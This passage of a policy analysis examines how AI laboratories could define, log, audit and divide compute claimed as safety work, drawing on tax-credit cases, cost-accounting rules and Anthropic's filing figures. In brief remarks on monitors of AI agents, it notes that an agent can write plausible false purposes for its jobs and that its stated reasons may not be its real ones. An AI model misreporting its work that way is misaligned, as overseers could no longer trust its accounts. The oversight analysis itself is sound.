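Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute rather than safety compute. They include any compute that makes AI systems more capable, even if the same work also makes them safer. Their main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company for any of these purposes. They call the remaining research non-capabilities research and allow it only minimal side effects on capability.

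They devote Supplement C of their proposal to this line, and concede that it is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. They think the exact wording matters less than the result: no company should be able to advance capabilities much with compute set aside for non-capabilities work.

Dean and Larsen draw the line strictly because they want to slow AI development by limiting compute for capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. Under a cap, a company gains by classifying capability work as something else, so doubtful cases have to count as capability work.

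Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, state what such a definition has to achieve. Cutting the compute it covers should substantially slow AI progress, even if companies redescribe their work to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. They point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities would meet these requirements, but they prefer a narrower definition, partly because it leaves companies free to spend compute on safety. They would still rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work go uncounted.

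If a developer applied such a strict line honestly, its safety share would be a minimum, because the numerator would exclude work that greatly improved a safeguard but also slightly improved the model. But the developer could not report all non-capabilities research as safety, because Westover and Sheffield's non-capabilities side can also include narrow product development. A better layout for a chat window, for example, improves neither the model's capabilities nor its safety.

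The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a different line, based on which automated AI research activities are likely to pose severe risks. That could work for a rule on dangerous research, but an auditor could not count everything else as safety work, because plenty of ordinary capability research would also fall outside the dangerous category.

Gan, an economist, shows why the overlap between safety and capability matters for policy. In his model, a regulator decides how a laboratory should divide its compute between capability research, safety research and customers, to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting lost customer services and delay. Committing to fixed shares before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm, as long as safety work does not also advance capability. If it does, the same shares have different consequences, and the regulator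 may have chosen shares it would have rejected had it known about the overlap.

In the model, the rate of capability progress is proportional to capability compute raised to a power between 0 and 1. If that power is one half, halving a laboratory's capability compute slows progress to about 71% of its former pace. Gan's baseline is a laboratory that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

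Suppose this laboratory moves ten percentage points of its compute from serving customers to safety. Its safety compute triples, and capability progress continues at the same pace if none of the safety work advances capability. But suppose, for illustration, that a third of all safety compute advances capability as effectively as capability research does. The share of compute that advances capability then rises from about 51.7% to 55%, and progress speeds up by about 3%. If the laboratory took the ten points from capability research instead, progress would slow by about 7%, compared with 11% without the overlap. A target for the safety share could therefore speed up capability progress, which some of the target's supporters want to slow.

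### Five cases

An examiner could classify a job by its purpose, activity or effect. Under the purpose test, the examiner looks at what the person who launched the job wanted to find out or achieve. Under the activity test, the examiner uses the code and data to see what the chips did. Under the effect test, the examiner needs to know whether the results made AI systems safer, more capable or both.

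The research tax credit defines qualifying work by its purpose and the activity involved, without considering its effect. Dean and Larsen mainly use effect to separate safety work from other work. Suppose the hypothetical lab's 600,000 safety hours come from the five projects below, and all of those hours are included in its research total.

| Project | GPU-hours claimed | Purpose | Activity | Effect |
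|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 100,000 | Safety | Unclear | Unclear |
| Preference training | 200,000 | Mixed | Capability | Mixed |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 120,000 | Safety | Safety | Safety, unless the results feed into training |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 80,000 | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Automated researcher improving oversight | 100,000 | Safety | Mixed | Mixed |

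The safety share is 6% if mixed purposes are allowed, 4% if safety has to be the only purpose, and 2% if a project has to pass all three tests. The laboratory has labelled everything correctly in all three cases.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model when it produces an answer. A researcher records the model's internal activity and looks for patterns, using much the same methods to study why the model lies as to study why it is bad at chess. An examiner can therefore learn little from the code about whether the work counts as safety research. The effect of the work may also stay unknown for months, until somebody uses the finding to build a lie detector or a better model. Only a statement of purpose written before the work began is likely to help the examiner classify it.

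Preference training teaches a model from judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use it to make models refuse harmful requests, and also to make them follow instructions and write answers people like, often in the same training run. A safety researcher may sincerely regard it as safety work, but it is also a large part of what makes a chatbot worth paying for. An examiner who looked at the activity would see an ordinary stage in building a product.

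Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. They work like any other test in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the answers, but the choice of tasks usually reveals the purpose. They can also affect safety directly. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that strong results in internal tests of OpenAI's Astra model were one of two events that led the company to pause some training.

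The classification can change after the evaluation ends. If the laboratory turns the hacking tasks into training exercises, the work that went into them also makes the next model more capable. Evaluators also sometimes train a model further to find out the most it can do, and another team could use what they learn.

Monitoring of AI agents passes all three tests, but it is not clearly research. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, and a monitor, often a second model, checks those steps for misconduct. OpenAI has a new monitoring system, and according to Constantin, the company slowed some of its training to meet standards that included monitoring. Monitoring is then a condition of continuing capability research, and an accountant might charge it to that research rather than to safety, much as a builder charges scaffolding to the building.

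Developers also use monitors to watch for misuse by customers. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities research, 4% to non-capabilities research and 4% to these monitors. If all the non-capabilities research were safety work, the safety share of research compute would be 5.9%. Adding the monitors to both the safety work and the total would raise the share to 11.1%.

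A separate category for monitoring would let readers see how much compute goes to it and how much goes to safety research. Lifland (2026) suggests as an example, in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, that companies divide their compute into AI research, safety research and serving customers. Monitoring has no obvious place among these, but Dean and Larsen give misuse monitors their own category.

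The automated researcher is the hardest project to classify. It is an AI agent that designs and runs experiments, in this case to improve oversight, or how people check what AI systems do. Suppose it trains a second model to find mistakes in code. People can use this checker to catch a dangerous agent. The laboratory can also make its next model a better programmer by rewarding it for code that the checker accepts, so the same GPU-hours contribute to both safety and capability.

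Purpose is also harder to establish, because a person gave the agent its overall task but did not choose each job. If the agent spent 30,000 of its 100,000 hours making itself faster, the project would fail the 80% rule, even though the person who set the task intended only safety work. Classifying every job by the agent's original instruction would hide those 30,000 hours.

### What a list of exclusions would settle

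A laboratory could settle many of these questions before it counted anything by excluding the following from its safety share:

- training a model for release, except for any part that the records show served only safety
- running a monitor or safeguard that is already in regular use, which the laboratory would report on a separate line
- repeating a test more often than its written plan requires
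- evaluations whose tasks or results the laboratory uses to train a more capable model
- general computing infrastructure that every team uses

Some of these exclusions adapt ideas from the research credit. The exclusion for safeguards in regular use resembles the credit's exclusion for products in commercial production, and the limit on repeated tests serves a similar purpose to its exclusion for duplication. That limit should not cover independent attempts to reproduce a result, which are part of good research. The evaluation exclusion has no such precedent and would be awkward to apply, because the laboratory might count a test as safety work, use it for training months later, and then have to correct the earlier figure.

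Surveys and other work that needs little compute would not require a rule. Westover and Sheffield point out, about their own definition, that how an activity is classified hardly matters if it uses negligible compute.

For the invented laboratory, the exclusions would remove the 200,000 hours of preference training, unless its records identified a part that served only safety. The 80,000 hours of monitoring would move to a separate line, as 0.8% of research compute. The 120,000 hours of evaluations would stay if they did not feed into training. Only the 200,000 hours of interpretability and automated research would remain undecided. The safety share would be between 1.2% and 3.2%, depending on who ruled on those hours and how.

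If their definition proves too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield suggest the simpler option of counting narrow safety work as capabilities instead of exempting it. That could suit a regulator that only wants to limit capability compute, but a developer that wants to publish a safety share would have no safety category left to report.

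## Recording what each job was for

An examiner can apply a definition of safety work only if the laboratory's records show what each job was for. Suppose the compute ledger has an entry for 12,800 GPU-hours on 512 chips, launched by a member of the safety team. The examiner can tell how long the chips ran, but not whether the job was safety work. Tax examiners have the same problem when a company can prove that it paid an engineer but cannot show what she worked on.

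### Linking costs to research

The nexus is the documented link between a sum claimed and the research it paid for. According to the IRS's *Research Credit Claims Audit Techniques Guide* (2008), a company may use any accounting method that identifies its research expenses by business component. A company that records its costs by project usually has this link already, but one that records them by department may not, because a department can do several kinds of work.

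Many claims mix the two methods and lose the link. Often, the company multiplies a department's payroll wages by the percentage of time that a manager remembers the staff spending on research. The manager may not have worked there in the year of the claim. The IRS tells examiners to reject arbitrary percentages without supporting records, and it regards a study without this link, which it calls a nexus, as impossible to audit.

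A laboratory could easily arrive at its safety share this way. Suppose the invented laboratory's safety department used 750,000 GPU-hours in the quarter, and its head estimated from memory that 80% went to safety work. That gives the 600,000 hours the laboratory claims. If the head had estimated 70%, the claim would be 525,000 hours and the safety share 5.25%. Nothing in the compute ledger would help an examiner decide which estimate was right.

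Applied Systems, a company with 450 employees, lost its research credit in the *Eustace* case because it could not link the salaries it claimed to qualifying research. A new tax manager had interviewed some of the staff and listed the salaries of 227 employees whose work he thought qualified. Six employees testified about their work. According to the IRS, the Tax Court called the reconstruction "unreliable, inaccurate, incomplete, and wholly insufficient" and declined to estimate what share of the salaries qualified. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2002.

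### A rule that companies write down their purpose first

The US government once tried to make companies document their research before they did it. In 1998 the Treasury and the IRS proposed that companies record the results of their experiments, and companies objected that commercial research does not always work that way. The final rule, in the Federal Register (2001), instead required a company to write down, before or early in a project, the main questions it wanted to answer and the information it hoped to obtain. Officials considered this a lighter duty and estimated that it would take each company an average of an hour and a half a year, or 18,000 hours for all 12,000 companies.

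The rule also gave companies a reason to write more than the minimum. At the time, research had to seek knowledge beyond what skilled professionals in the field already shared. If a company explained in advance why it expected to find such knowledge, showed that it had done the research, and cooperated with the examiner, the IRS had to presume that it met this requirement. The IRS could rebut this presumption only by showing that the information was already common knowledge in the field.

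Companies complained, and the Treasury and the IRS announced a review within four weeks. In December 2001 they proposed to drop the requirement. The IRS's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities* explained that research varies too much between companies for a single way of documenting it, and that the credit already forced companies to keep records they would not otherwise need. Congress had also warned in 1999 against making the credit depend on unreasonable record-keeping. The final version, in the IRS's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2004), added no record-keeping duty beyond the one that applies to all taxpayers.

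The Code of Federal Regulations still requires a company to keep records "in sufficiently usable form and detail" to show that its expenses are eligible. The Tax Adviser notes a lack of official guidance on what documentation is sufficient. Some authorities read the standard strictly. In *Gathering Timely Documentation to Support an Indiana Research Expense Credit Claim*, the Indiana Department of Revenue interprets it as requiring records for each project and tells companies to gather them in good time.

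Companies therefore became free to choose the form of their records, but they still had to prove their claims. Without notes made during a project, it is hard to show years later that the project was a process of experimentation.

### What examiners still ask for

IRS examiners base their work on contemporaneous records, meaning records the company made during the research. The IRS suggests that examiners start with a meeting about which records exist, then send several short requests instead of one long one. The company made most of the requested documents for some other purpose, so its employees were less likely to have written them with the tax credit in mind.

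An AI laboratory has similar documents.

| What a tax examiner requests | Equivalent at an AI laboratory | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Project authorisations, budgets and work orders | Requests for chips, and the decisions on them | The reason the team gave for needing the compute |
| Progress reports and minutes of project meetings | Experiment notes and team messages | Whether the purpose changed along the way |
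| Laboratory data | Code, settings and results | What the chips did |
| Papers for managers and the board | Internal plans for dividing compute | Whether managers described the project as safety work among themselves |
| Published papers and press releases | Research papers and notes on new models | Whether the results went into a product |

A mismatch between two of these documents would be more informative than either alone. If a team asked for 50,000 GPU-hours to improve a model's coding scores, and the compute ledger lists the same hours as safety work, the examiner can ask the team to explain the difference.

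Interviews can fill gaps in the documents. The IRS accepts credible testimony from people who know the work as a supplement to the records, and it recommends that examiners bring a colleague to take notes. It also tells examiners to consider whether the witness did the research personally and how long ago. The delay matters even more for compute, because a researcher may launch hundreds of jobs in a quarter and will soon forget what most of them were for.

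A company that claims an increase also needs its earlier records. Research, Inc. lost its credit because it had destroyed the documents that would have shown what it spent on similar projects in earlier years. A laboratory that announces a rise in its safety share would likewise need to keep records from both periods.

Since 2004, large and medium-sized companies have been able to agree with the IRS in advance on which records will support their claims for the research tax credit. If a company keeps those records, the IRS will generally not refuse the credit for lack of evidence, though it can still decide that the work was not qualified research. An evaluator and a laboratory could make the same kind of agreement before a quarter begins. Otherwise, the laboratory may learn which records it needed only when it is too late to make them.

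### When an estimate is enough

A company without complete records can sometimes rely on an estimate. According to the IRS, courts allow this only if the company has no contemporaneous records, proves that it did qualified research, and is not to blame for the missing detail. The exact amount must be the only open question, and the company needs facts to support each assumption behind its estimate. Two disputes over sums much smaller than a laboratory's compute bill show how hard these conditions are to meet.

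Siemer Milling, a flour company in Illinois, claimed credits of $122,424 and $116,246 for two years of work that included heat-treating flour and disinfecting grain with ozone. The United States Tax Court's *Siemer Milling Company v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2019) describes a file of test orders, recipes, laboratory results and accounts of experiments. But many of the documents had no date or known author, and only one person who had taken part in the projects testified.

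Siemer claimed that a new milling machine could run at only 3,600 rotations per minute and that the company had been trying to find out whether it could go faster. One document undermined this account, because the manufacturer had already given Siemer data that included tests at up to 5,000 rotations per minute.

Siemer lost the whole credit. Moss Adams' *Tax Court Emphasizes Documentation is Required for R&D Tax Credit Eligibility* attributes the loss largely to missing documentation. Bloomberg Tax's *Case* (2019) reports the court's finding that the company had not proved its projects met the tests for qualified research. These explanations are consistent, because a company must provide evidence that it meets each test. The court accepted that Siemer had relied on its accountants in good faith, so careless records don't necessarily mean that a claim is dishonest.

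The second dispute concerned Nevco, a scoreboard maker. Its owner claimed the credit for the salary and bonus of the company's president, who undoubtedly spent a lot of time on research. The Tax Court refused to allow it, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2024 (*Moore v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, FindLaw). Nevco's payroll records showed how long employees worked but not what they worked on, and the president could not say, even roughly, how much of his time went to qualified research.

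The appeals court treated the lack of written records as a big problem, but there was also no estimate, so nobody could calculate the credit. The IRS had been willing to accept the salary of Nevco's director of engineering, so the difficulty lay with one person's mixed duties and not with the research itself. An examiner would face the same difficulty with a training run that many teams use, because everyone may agree that some of it served safety without being able to say how much.

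### The new section of the tax form

The IRS has begun to collect some of this information before any examination starts. In Section G of the research-credit form, a company lists its largest business components and combines the rest in a single line. Companies with at most $1.5 million of research expenses and at most $50 million of average annual receipts are exempt from this section, as are certain small start-ups.

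For each component on the list, the company separately reports its spending on wages, supplies, rented computers and outside research. It also has to split the wages by what the employees did. The IRS's examples are a scientist who runs experiments (direct research), the scientist's immediate manager (direct supervision), and a worker who cleans the equipment (support). A more senior manager does not count as direct supervision, and the clerk who prepares the scientist's pay does not count as support.

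The company has to identify each component in a way that matches its own books, so an examiner can trace a line on the form to the records behind it. This link is a small-scale nexus and the feature most worth copying.

Under the same 80% rule, the invented laboratory would list four of its five safety projects: preference training (200,000 GPU-hours), evaluations (120,000), interpretability (100,000) and the automated researcher (100,000). Together these make up 520,000 of the 600,000 hours, or 87%. The 80,000 hours of monitoring would go into the combined line.

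The laboratory could also split each project's hours as the form splits wages. Of the 120,000 hours of evaluations, 90,000 might have gone to running the model on the tasks, 10,000 to an AI agent that planned and checked those runs, and 20,000 to preparing the tasks. A project with 5,000 hours of experiments and 95,000 of "support" would be easy to spot.

The form would not capture most of a laboratory's compute. A company can claim for rented computers only if they are off its premises and it is neither their operator nor their main user. A laboratory's own chips do not qualify, so tax examiners' experience with payroll records is more useful here than their experience with computers.

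### What computers record without help

A timesheet depends on an employee remembering the week accurately and reporting it honestly. The software that assigns jobs to chips avoids this problem by automatically creating an entry for every job that goes through it. It can record how many chips a job used and when the job started and stopped. A job cannot easily use hundreds of chips without appearing in these records.

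A timesheet has an advantage over a bare machine log because the employee names the project. The log is more like Nevco's payroll records, which were reliable about hours but didn't list tasks. A job's code and data narrow down its possible purposes, but for work such as interpretability they are often not enough to identify the actual one.

Dean and Larsen propose a log with much more detail than a list of jobs and hours. Every entry would include the GPU-hours, the chip type and when the job ran. The other fields would depend on the kind of work.

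| Kind of work | Who is responsible | What else the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets, the jobs and agents that this job started, and any agent that started it |
| Running models for customers | Customer's account or access key | Model, amount of text processed, transcript, and whether the result feeds into training |
| Running models inside the company | Access key | The same, with links to any research jobs that the model launched |
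| Monitoring | Owner | Model, amount of text processed, transcript, and links to the work it monitors |

The log would leave out transcripts where the company has promised not to keep the data.

The links between jobs would be especially useful for auditing work done by AI agents. If an agent launches 3,000 experiments, an examiner can trace them to the agent and then to whoever set it to work. The agent's internal transcript may also show how it chose its experiments, which human researchers seldom record as they work. However, the reasons an agent writes down are not necessarily its real ones.

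The log Dean and Larsen propose has no field for a job's purpose. The omission is reasonable for them because they classify work mainly by its effect. They would have AI systems and people classify jobs afterwards from the other fields. But an examiner certifying a safety share would also want a purpose field.

### A sample entry

The invented laboratory could add a purpose field to the log and require an answer before a job starts. One of its evaluation jobs might then look like this:

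| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job | 48213, launched 12 May at 14:05 |
| Owner | Employee 0317, evaluations team |
| Launched by | The owner |
| Project | Dangerous-capability evaluations |
| Purpose stated at launch | Find out whether the new model can break into a test network without human help |
| Planned use of the result | Decide whether the model needs more safeguards before release |
| Model | Unreleased model, version of 9 May |
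| Code and data | Evaluation program, version 88; 400 hacking tasks |
| Chips and time | 512 chips for 25 hours |
| GPU-hours | 12,800 |
| Used in training | No |
| Category | Safety |
| Later edits | 9 June, employee 0952: "Used in training" changed to yes, because another team trained a model on the transcripts. Category changed to capability. |

The purpose is more useful than "alignment research" or "safety testing" because it is specific enough to be proved wrong. An examiner can check whether the 400 tasks involve breaking into networks and whether anyone used the result to decide on safeguards. Stating the planned use also adds a detail that a careless or dishonest owner might get wrong.

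The last row matters because a label can be accurate when a job launches but inaccurate a month later. If the lab excludes evaluations that it later uses for training, the June edit removes 12,800 GPU-hours from its claim, reducing the safety work to 587,200 GPU-hours and the share to just under 5.9%.

Edits can also add hours to the safety total. Suppose 40,000 of the 600,000 hours were labeled as safety work only through edits in the last week of the quarter. Under the original labels, the share would be 5.6%. Some such edits correct real omissions, such as a safety test that a product engineer ran under the product's name, so the laboratory should allow them. But it should keep the original entry, require a reason for each change and tell the examiner how much the edits added.

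A purpose recorded when a job is launched may still be false. An AI agent can easily write a specific and convincing purpose for each of its 3,000 experiments. For those jobs, the examiner would do better to check what instruction a person gave the agent, and then whether the experiments stayed within it.

Unannounced checks could help establish the purpose of jobs that people launch. Auditors of US government contracts make visits called floor checks to compare what employees are doing with their timesheets. An evaluator with access to the compute ledger could similarly pick some running jobs, call their owners within the hour and ask what the jobs were for. The owners would have little time to agree on an answer. This would work best for long jobs, because a four-minute job would usually finish before the evaluator reached its owner.

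### What the laboratory would publish

Most of a compute ledger is too sensitive to publish, so outsiders would see only a summary. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish one as often as every two weeks, with these contents:

- an estimate of how the company divided its compute
- the method behind the estimate and the method of auditing it
- possible mistakes, discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate
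- the ratios for converting different types of chip into one unit
- descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company classed as non-capabilities research

Anthropic's 6% figure is based on a single sample week. Regular publication would deal with this weakness, because a company that reports on every two-week period can't choose which week to report.

The 30 projects would come from a random draw in which each project's chance of selection is proportional to its compute. In Section G, by contrast, the company lists its largest components and knows in advance that the small ones will go into the combined line. A laboratory could hide doubtful work in that line by splitting it into small projects. In a random draw, each of those projects would have some chance of selection, and together they would have about the same chance as the original. A random draw could still leave out a fairly large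 project, so a laboratory could reasonably publish descriptions of both its largest projects and a random selection of the others.

Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish through a channel where false statements are punishable. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers, and move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation later. They admit that executives could still lie, or staff could mislead them. But they expect a chief executive and board with something to lose to do a good deal of checking themselves.

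### Whether the paperwork is worth it

The burden of keeping records has also been an issue for Section G. After the IRS published drafts of the form and its instructions in 2024, some commenters asked for more time. In October 2025, the IRS (2025) extended the comment period on the instructions to the end of March 2026, partly "to alleviate taxpayer burden". It also left Section G optional for tax year 2025 while the consultation continued, and kept the exemption for smaller claimants.

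In the case of the tax credit, the burden is a fair objection. A company may have good reasons to organise its accounts by department and no use for a second set organised by component, and it has to produce that second set even if nobody examines the form. But the law already requires the company to apply the research tests to each component, so a company that finds Section G impossible to complete may have had a weak claim all along.

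Keeping these records should take less work for compute. A laboratory already needs to know which jobs are using its chips, if only to decide who gets them next, so most of the fields would be filled in automatically. The main addition is the purpose field. If the invented laboratory's 10,000,000 research hours came from 20,000 jobs, and each job's owner spent a minute recording its purpose, the total would be about 333 hours of staff time in the quarter, or roughly two-thirds of one full-time employee's hours.

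The estimate could be far too low for a laboratory that runs millions of tiny jobs. Such a laboratory could state the purpose once for each project, let small jobs inherit it, and write a separate statement only for jobs above, say, 1,000 GPU-hours. The threshold should apply to an owner's related jobs combined, because otherwise a researcher could avoid it by splitting a 5,000-GPU-hour experiment into ten jobs.

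The purpose of exploratory research is harder to record. A researcher who notices something odd in a model may want to look into it before knowing whether it has to do with safety, and will make up a purpose if the form requires one. The lab could accept "not yet known" as an answer and leave the job's hours out of the safety share until its owner can explain what it was for.

A laboratory should record a purpose for every research job. If only people who claimed to be doing safety work had to give one, some would leave the label off to avoid the trouble, and the amount of safety work would look smaller than it is. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier call for accounting standards that leave fewer opportunities for gaming without discouraging companies from reducing risks. Asking about every job would serve both aims, because safety researchers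 would have no more paperwork than other researchers, and an examiner could also search the capability jobs for anything the laboratory had missed.

The lab could encourage fuller answers by reviving the approach of the 2001 tax rule. If a job's owner recorded a specific safety purpose before launch, and the code and data were consistent with it, the job would count as safety work unless the evaluator showed otherwise. A job without such a record would count as capability work unless its owner later found evidence to prove that it was safety work.

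## Dividing shared and dual-purpose compute

If a job has two purposes, as preference training often does, even a complete compute ledger cannot show how many of the job's hours were safety work. Accountants have three main ways of dividing a shared cost like this.

Suppose a ferry carries passengers and mail. A crossing costs $1,000 and would cost $950 without the mail. If the ferry company attributes the full cost to the main purpose, it assigns all $1,000 to the passengers and nothing to the mail. If it uses incremental cost, it assigns the mail the $50 that the mail adds. The company can also choose an allocation key, a measure for dividing the cost among uses. If the key is deck space and the mail takes up 20% of the deck, the company assigns $200 to the mail.

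The company needs the $50 figure to decide whether carrying mail is worthwhile, and the $200 figure to negotiate a postal contract that should cover a fair part of the fuel. Using a figure calculated for one decision to make the other causes problems.

### Supplies that the factory would have used anyway

The courts applied incremental cost to the research credit in a case involving Union Carbide, a chemicals company. Union Carbide had tested new processes on working production lines and sold the products as usual. In one test, it tried a treatment to reduce carbon deposits in furnaces. The company claimed the credit for the raw materials used in the tests, including those it would have bought anyway for ordinary production.

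Union Carbide had an argument based on the wording of the law, because the credit covers supplies used in qualified research and the company had used these materials while doing research. The Tax Court rejected the claim in 2009, and the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision in 2012. The courts treated materials that production would have used anyway as at most an indirect research cost, which the credit does not cover. Congress meant the credit to encourage extra research, and paying for a company's ordinary raw materials does not do that. If a plant uses $1,000,000 of materials in a normal week and $1,020,000 in a week with a test, only the extra $20,000 is a cost of the test.

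An AI laboratory could make a claim much like Union Carbide's by counting part of a model's training as safety research, because its safety team can't study the model until it has been trained. Suppose the invented laboratory spent 3,000,000 of its research hours training a new model, and its safety team later accounted for 5% of the model's use inside the company. A key based on use would add 150,000 hours to the safety total and raise the safety share from 6% to 7.5%. Under incremental cost the training would add nothing, because the laboratory would have trained the model anyway. Incremental cost gives the better result here, since the key would let a laboratory raise its safety share by training a bigger product.

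The answer changes if the training run is itself the experiment. Safety researchers sometimes train a model with a deliberate flaw to see whether their tests can find it. If the laboratory never meant to release that model, ordinary production would not have used those computing hours, so all of them can count as safety compute.

### Wages and the 80% rule

The research credit normally divides wages by working time. If an engineer earns $200,000 and spends 60% of her time on qualified research, the company can count $120,000. But if she spends at least 80% of her time on it, the rules treat all her work as qualified, and the company can count the full $200,000. At 79% it could count only $158,000, so going from 79% to 80% adds $42,000.

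This rule is more lenient than the 80% test for a business component, because an employee who falls short still counts in part. It also saves some paperwork, since few companies would want to record separately each hour that a full-time researcher spends in staff meetings or filling in forms.

The case for rounding up is weaker for chips than for staff, who spend some of their time in meetings. Suppose the invented laboratory's safety team has its own group of chips, which ran for 500,000 GPU-hours in the quarter, 400,000 of them on safety work. The 80% rule would let the laboratory count the other 100,000 hours as well, raising its safety share by a full percentage point. Rounding up would save hardly any work, because the compute ledger already lists safety jobs and other jobs separately.

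### Direct and indirect costs in company accounts

Accounting Standards Codification Topic 730 (ASC 730) is the US accounting rule for research and development. It sorts research costs into five categories.

| Category | What counts as research cost | Example at an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Materials, equipment and facilities | The full cost at once if the item has no other future use, otherwise its depreciation while research uses it | Chips that the laboratory owns |
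| Personnel | Pay and related costs of people doing research | Researchers and research engineers |
| Intangible assets bought from others | The same test of other future uses | A licensed collection of text |
| Contract services | Research that others do for the company | An outside firm that tests a model |
| Indirect costs | A reasonable share, leaving out general administration that is not clearly related to research | Staff who keep the data centre running |

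A chip can usually be put to other uses later, so its owner spreads the cost over the chip's life. If a chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years, it costs $6,000 a year. If half its hours in one year go to research and half to answering customers, allocating the cost by hours assigns $3,000 to research. ASC 730 requires a reasonable share but does not prescribe this method, so two companies could use different methods and both satisfy their auditors.

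The tax credit has stricter rules on indirect costs. The IRS tells examiners that pay for secretaries and in-house patent lawyers usually does not qualify, even if they support researchers. Electricity and other utilities generally do not qualify either. A company can claim an extraordinary utility cost if it proves that the cost was extraordinary. Comparing electricity use per square foot in its offices and its research building is not enough, because higher use in the research building does not prove that research was the reason.

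The strictest rules for dividing shared costs apply to companies with large US government contracts. Some of these contracts repay the company's costs and others pay a fixed price, so the company gains by shifting shared costs onto the contracts that repay them. The government's Cost Accounting Standards limit this. Under Standard 418, a company must state in writing which costs it treats as direct and which as indirect, and apply that policy consistently. It must also group similar indirect costs into pools and divide each pool according to what caused the costs or who benefited from them.

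Standard 418 also ranks the possible keys. A measure of the resources each activity consumed comes first, then a measure of what the activity produced. A company may use a looser substitute only if neither is practical. For a wind tunnel that several aircraft programmes share, hours of use would therefore rank above the number of tests completed, and both would rank above the number of engineers on each programme. Larger contractors file a description of their keys with the government and have to work out how any change to a key affects their contracts.

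### How Anthropic's accounts divide compute

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, on 26 October, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The filing gave outsiders a view of how the company divides its compute bill. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*.

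The accounts split this sum across three headings. Cost of revenue covers serving paying customers, and research and development covers training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Compute for non-paying Claude users appears to fall under sales and marketing, though most of that heading is fees to partners such as the cloud companies that resell Claude. The figures below come from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* by Tom's Hardware, which estimated the second and third rows itself.

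| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share of compute, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | At most 27% |
| Free access | At most $0.12 billion | At most $0.64 billion | At most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $1.20 billion | At least $5.93 billion | At least 66% |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 100% |

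Even the first row is only an upper limit for compute, presumably because cost of revenue can include other items, such as support staff.

On this reading, one chip could appear under all three headings in a single day. It might serve a paying customer in the morning, a free user at noon and an Anthropic researcher in the afternoon, doing the same kind of calculation each time. The heading depends on who uses the chip and why, so the company needs a rule for dividing the chip's cost.

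Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware reports that it does not disclose how it decides the split. The company filed an amended S-1 on 2 November. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* similarly reports from the amendment that Anthropic manages its capacity as one pool and assigns it wherever it is most productive. This explains how the company schedules its chips but not how it accounts for their cost. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* lists gaps that the amendment filled, including third-quarter results and contractual commitments, but the list does not include a method for dividing compute.

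Anthropic must have some method for dividing shared compute, because it could not have produced the figures without one, and its auditors would normally have examined it. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, call for more operating metrics and point out that the SEC can request further information, which could include this method. They expect the filing to set a precedent for other AI laboratories that go public. A paragraph describing the method would be a small addition to the filing and would help readers interpret most of its cost figures.

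Safety is not one of the three headings. Safety research probably falls under research and development, and safeguards that run alongside customers' requests may fall under cost of revenue. An evaluator could not read the safety share off the accounts, but could ask whether the laboratory divides shared jobs the same way in its accounts and its safety claim. The evaluator would want an explanation if a laboratory told investors that a training run was product development but told the public that it was safety work.

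### How much the method can matter

Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue, depends heavily on how the company classifies its costs. For the first half of 2026, it was about 85%. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* moved half of all research and development spending into cost of revenue, which lowered the margin to about 55.5%. OnlyCFO chose one half arbitrarily to show how sensitive the margin is.

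Some of that spending arguably should be moved out of research. Models released in the six months to the end of September brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so the company has to keep developing new models to keep its customers. That makes some of the development spending more like a routine operating cost. On the other hand, software companies usually book development under research, and Anthropic would be harder to compare with them if it did otherwise.

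Anthropic's accounting for free users is an earlier example. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reported in November 2025 that the company's 2024 gross margin was minus 94% counting only the cost of serving paying users, and minus 109% counting all users. For 2028, Anthropic expected 77% and 75%. Including free users lowered the margin by 15 percentage points in 2024 but by only two in the 2028 forecast, because the company expected revenue to grow much faster than the cost of free access. A rule for shared costs matters most when those costs are large relative to the figure they affect. Dual-purpose work could easily be half of a lab's safety claim, so the rule for dividing it may matter more than all labelling errors combined.

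### Why hours are easier to divide than dollars

A laboratory could also state its safety share in dollars, as a company does for its research costs, but it would then have to decide what each hour of compute cost. Anthropic's compute bill for the first nine months of 2026 was $18.8 billion, according to CNN Chile, which leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter. About $5 billion of that went to short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts.

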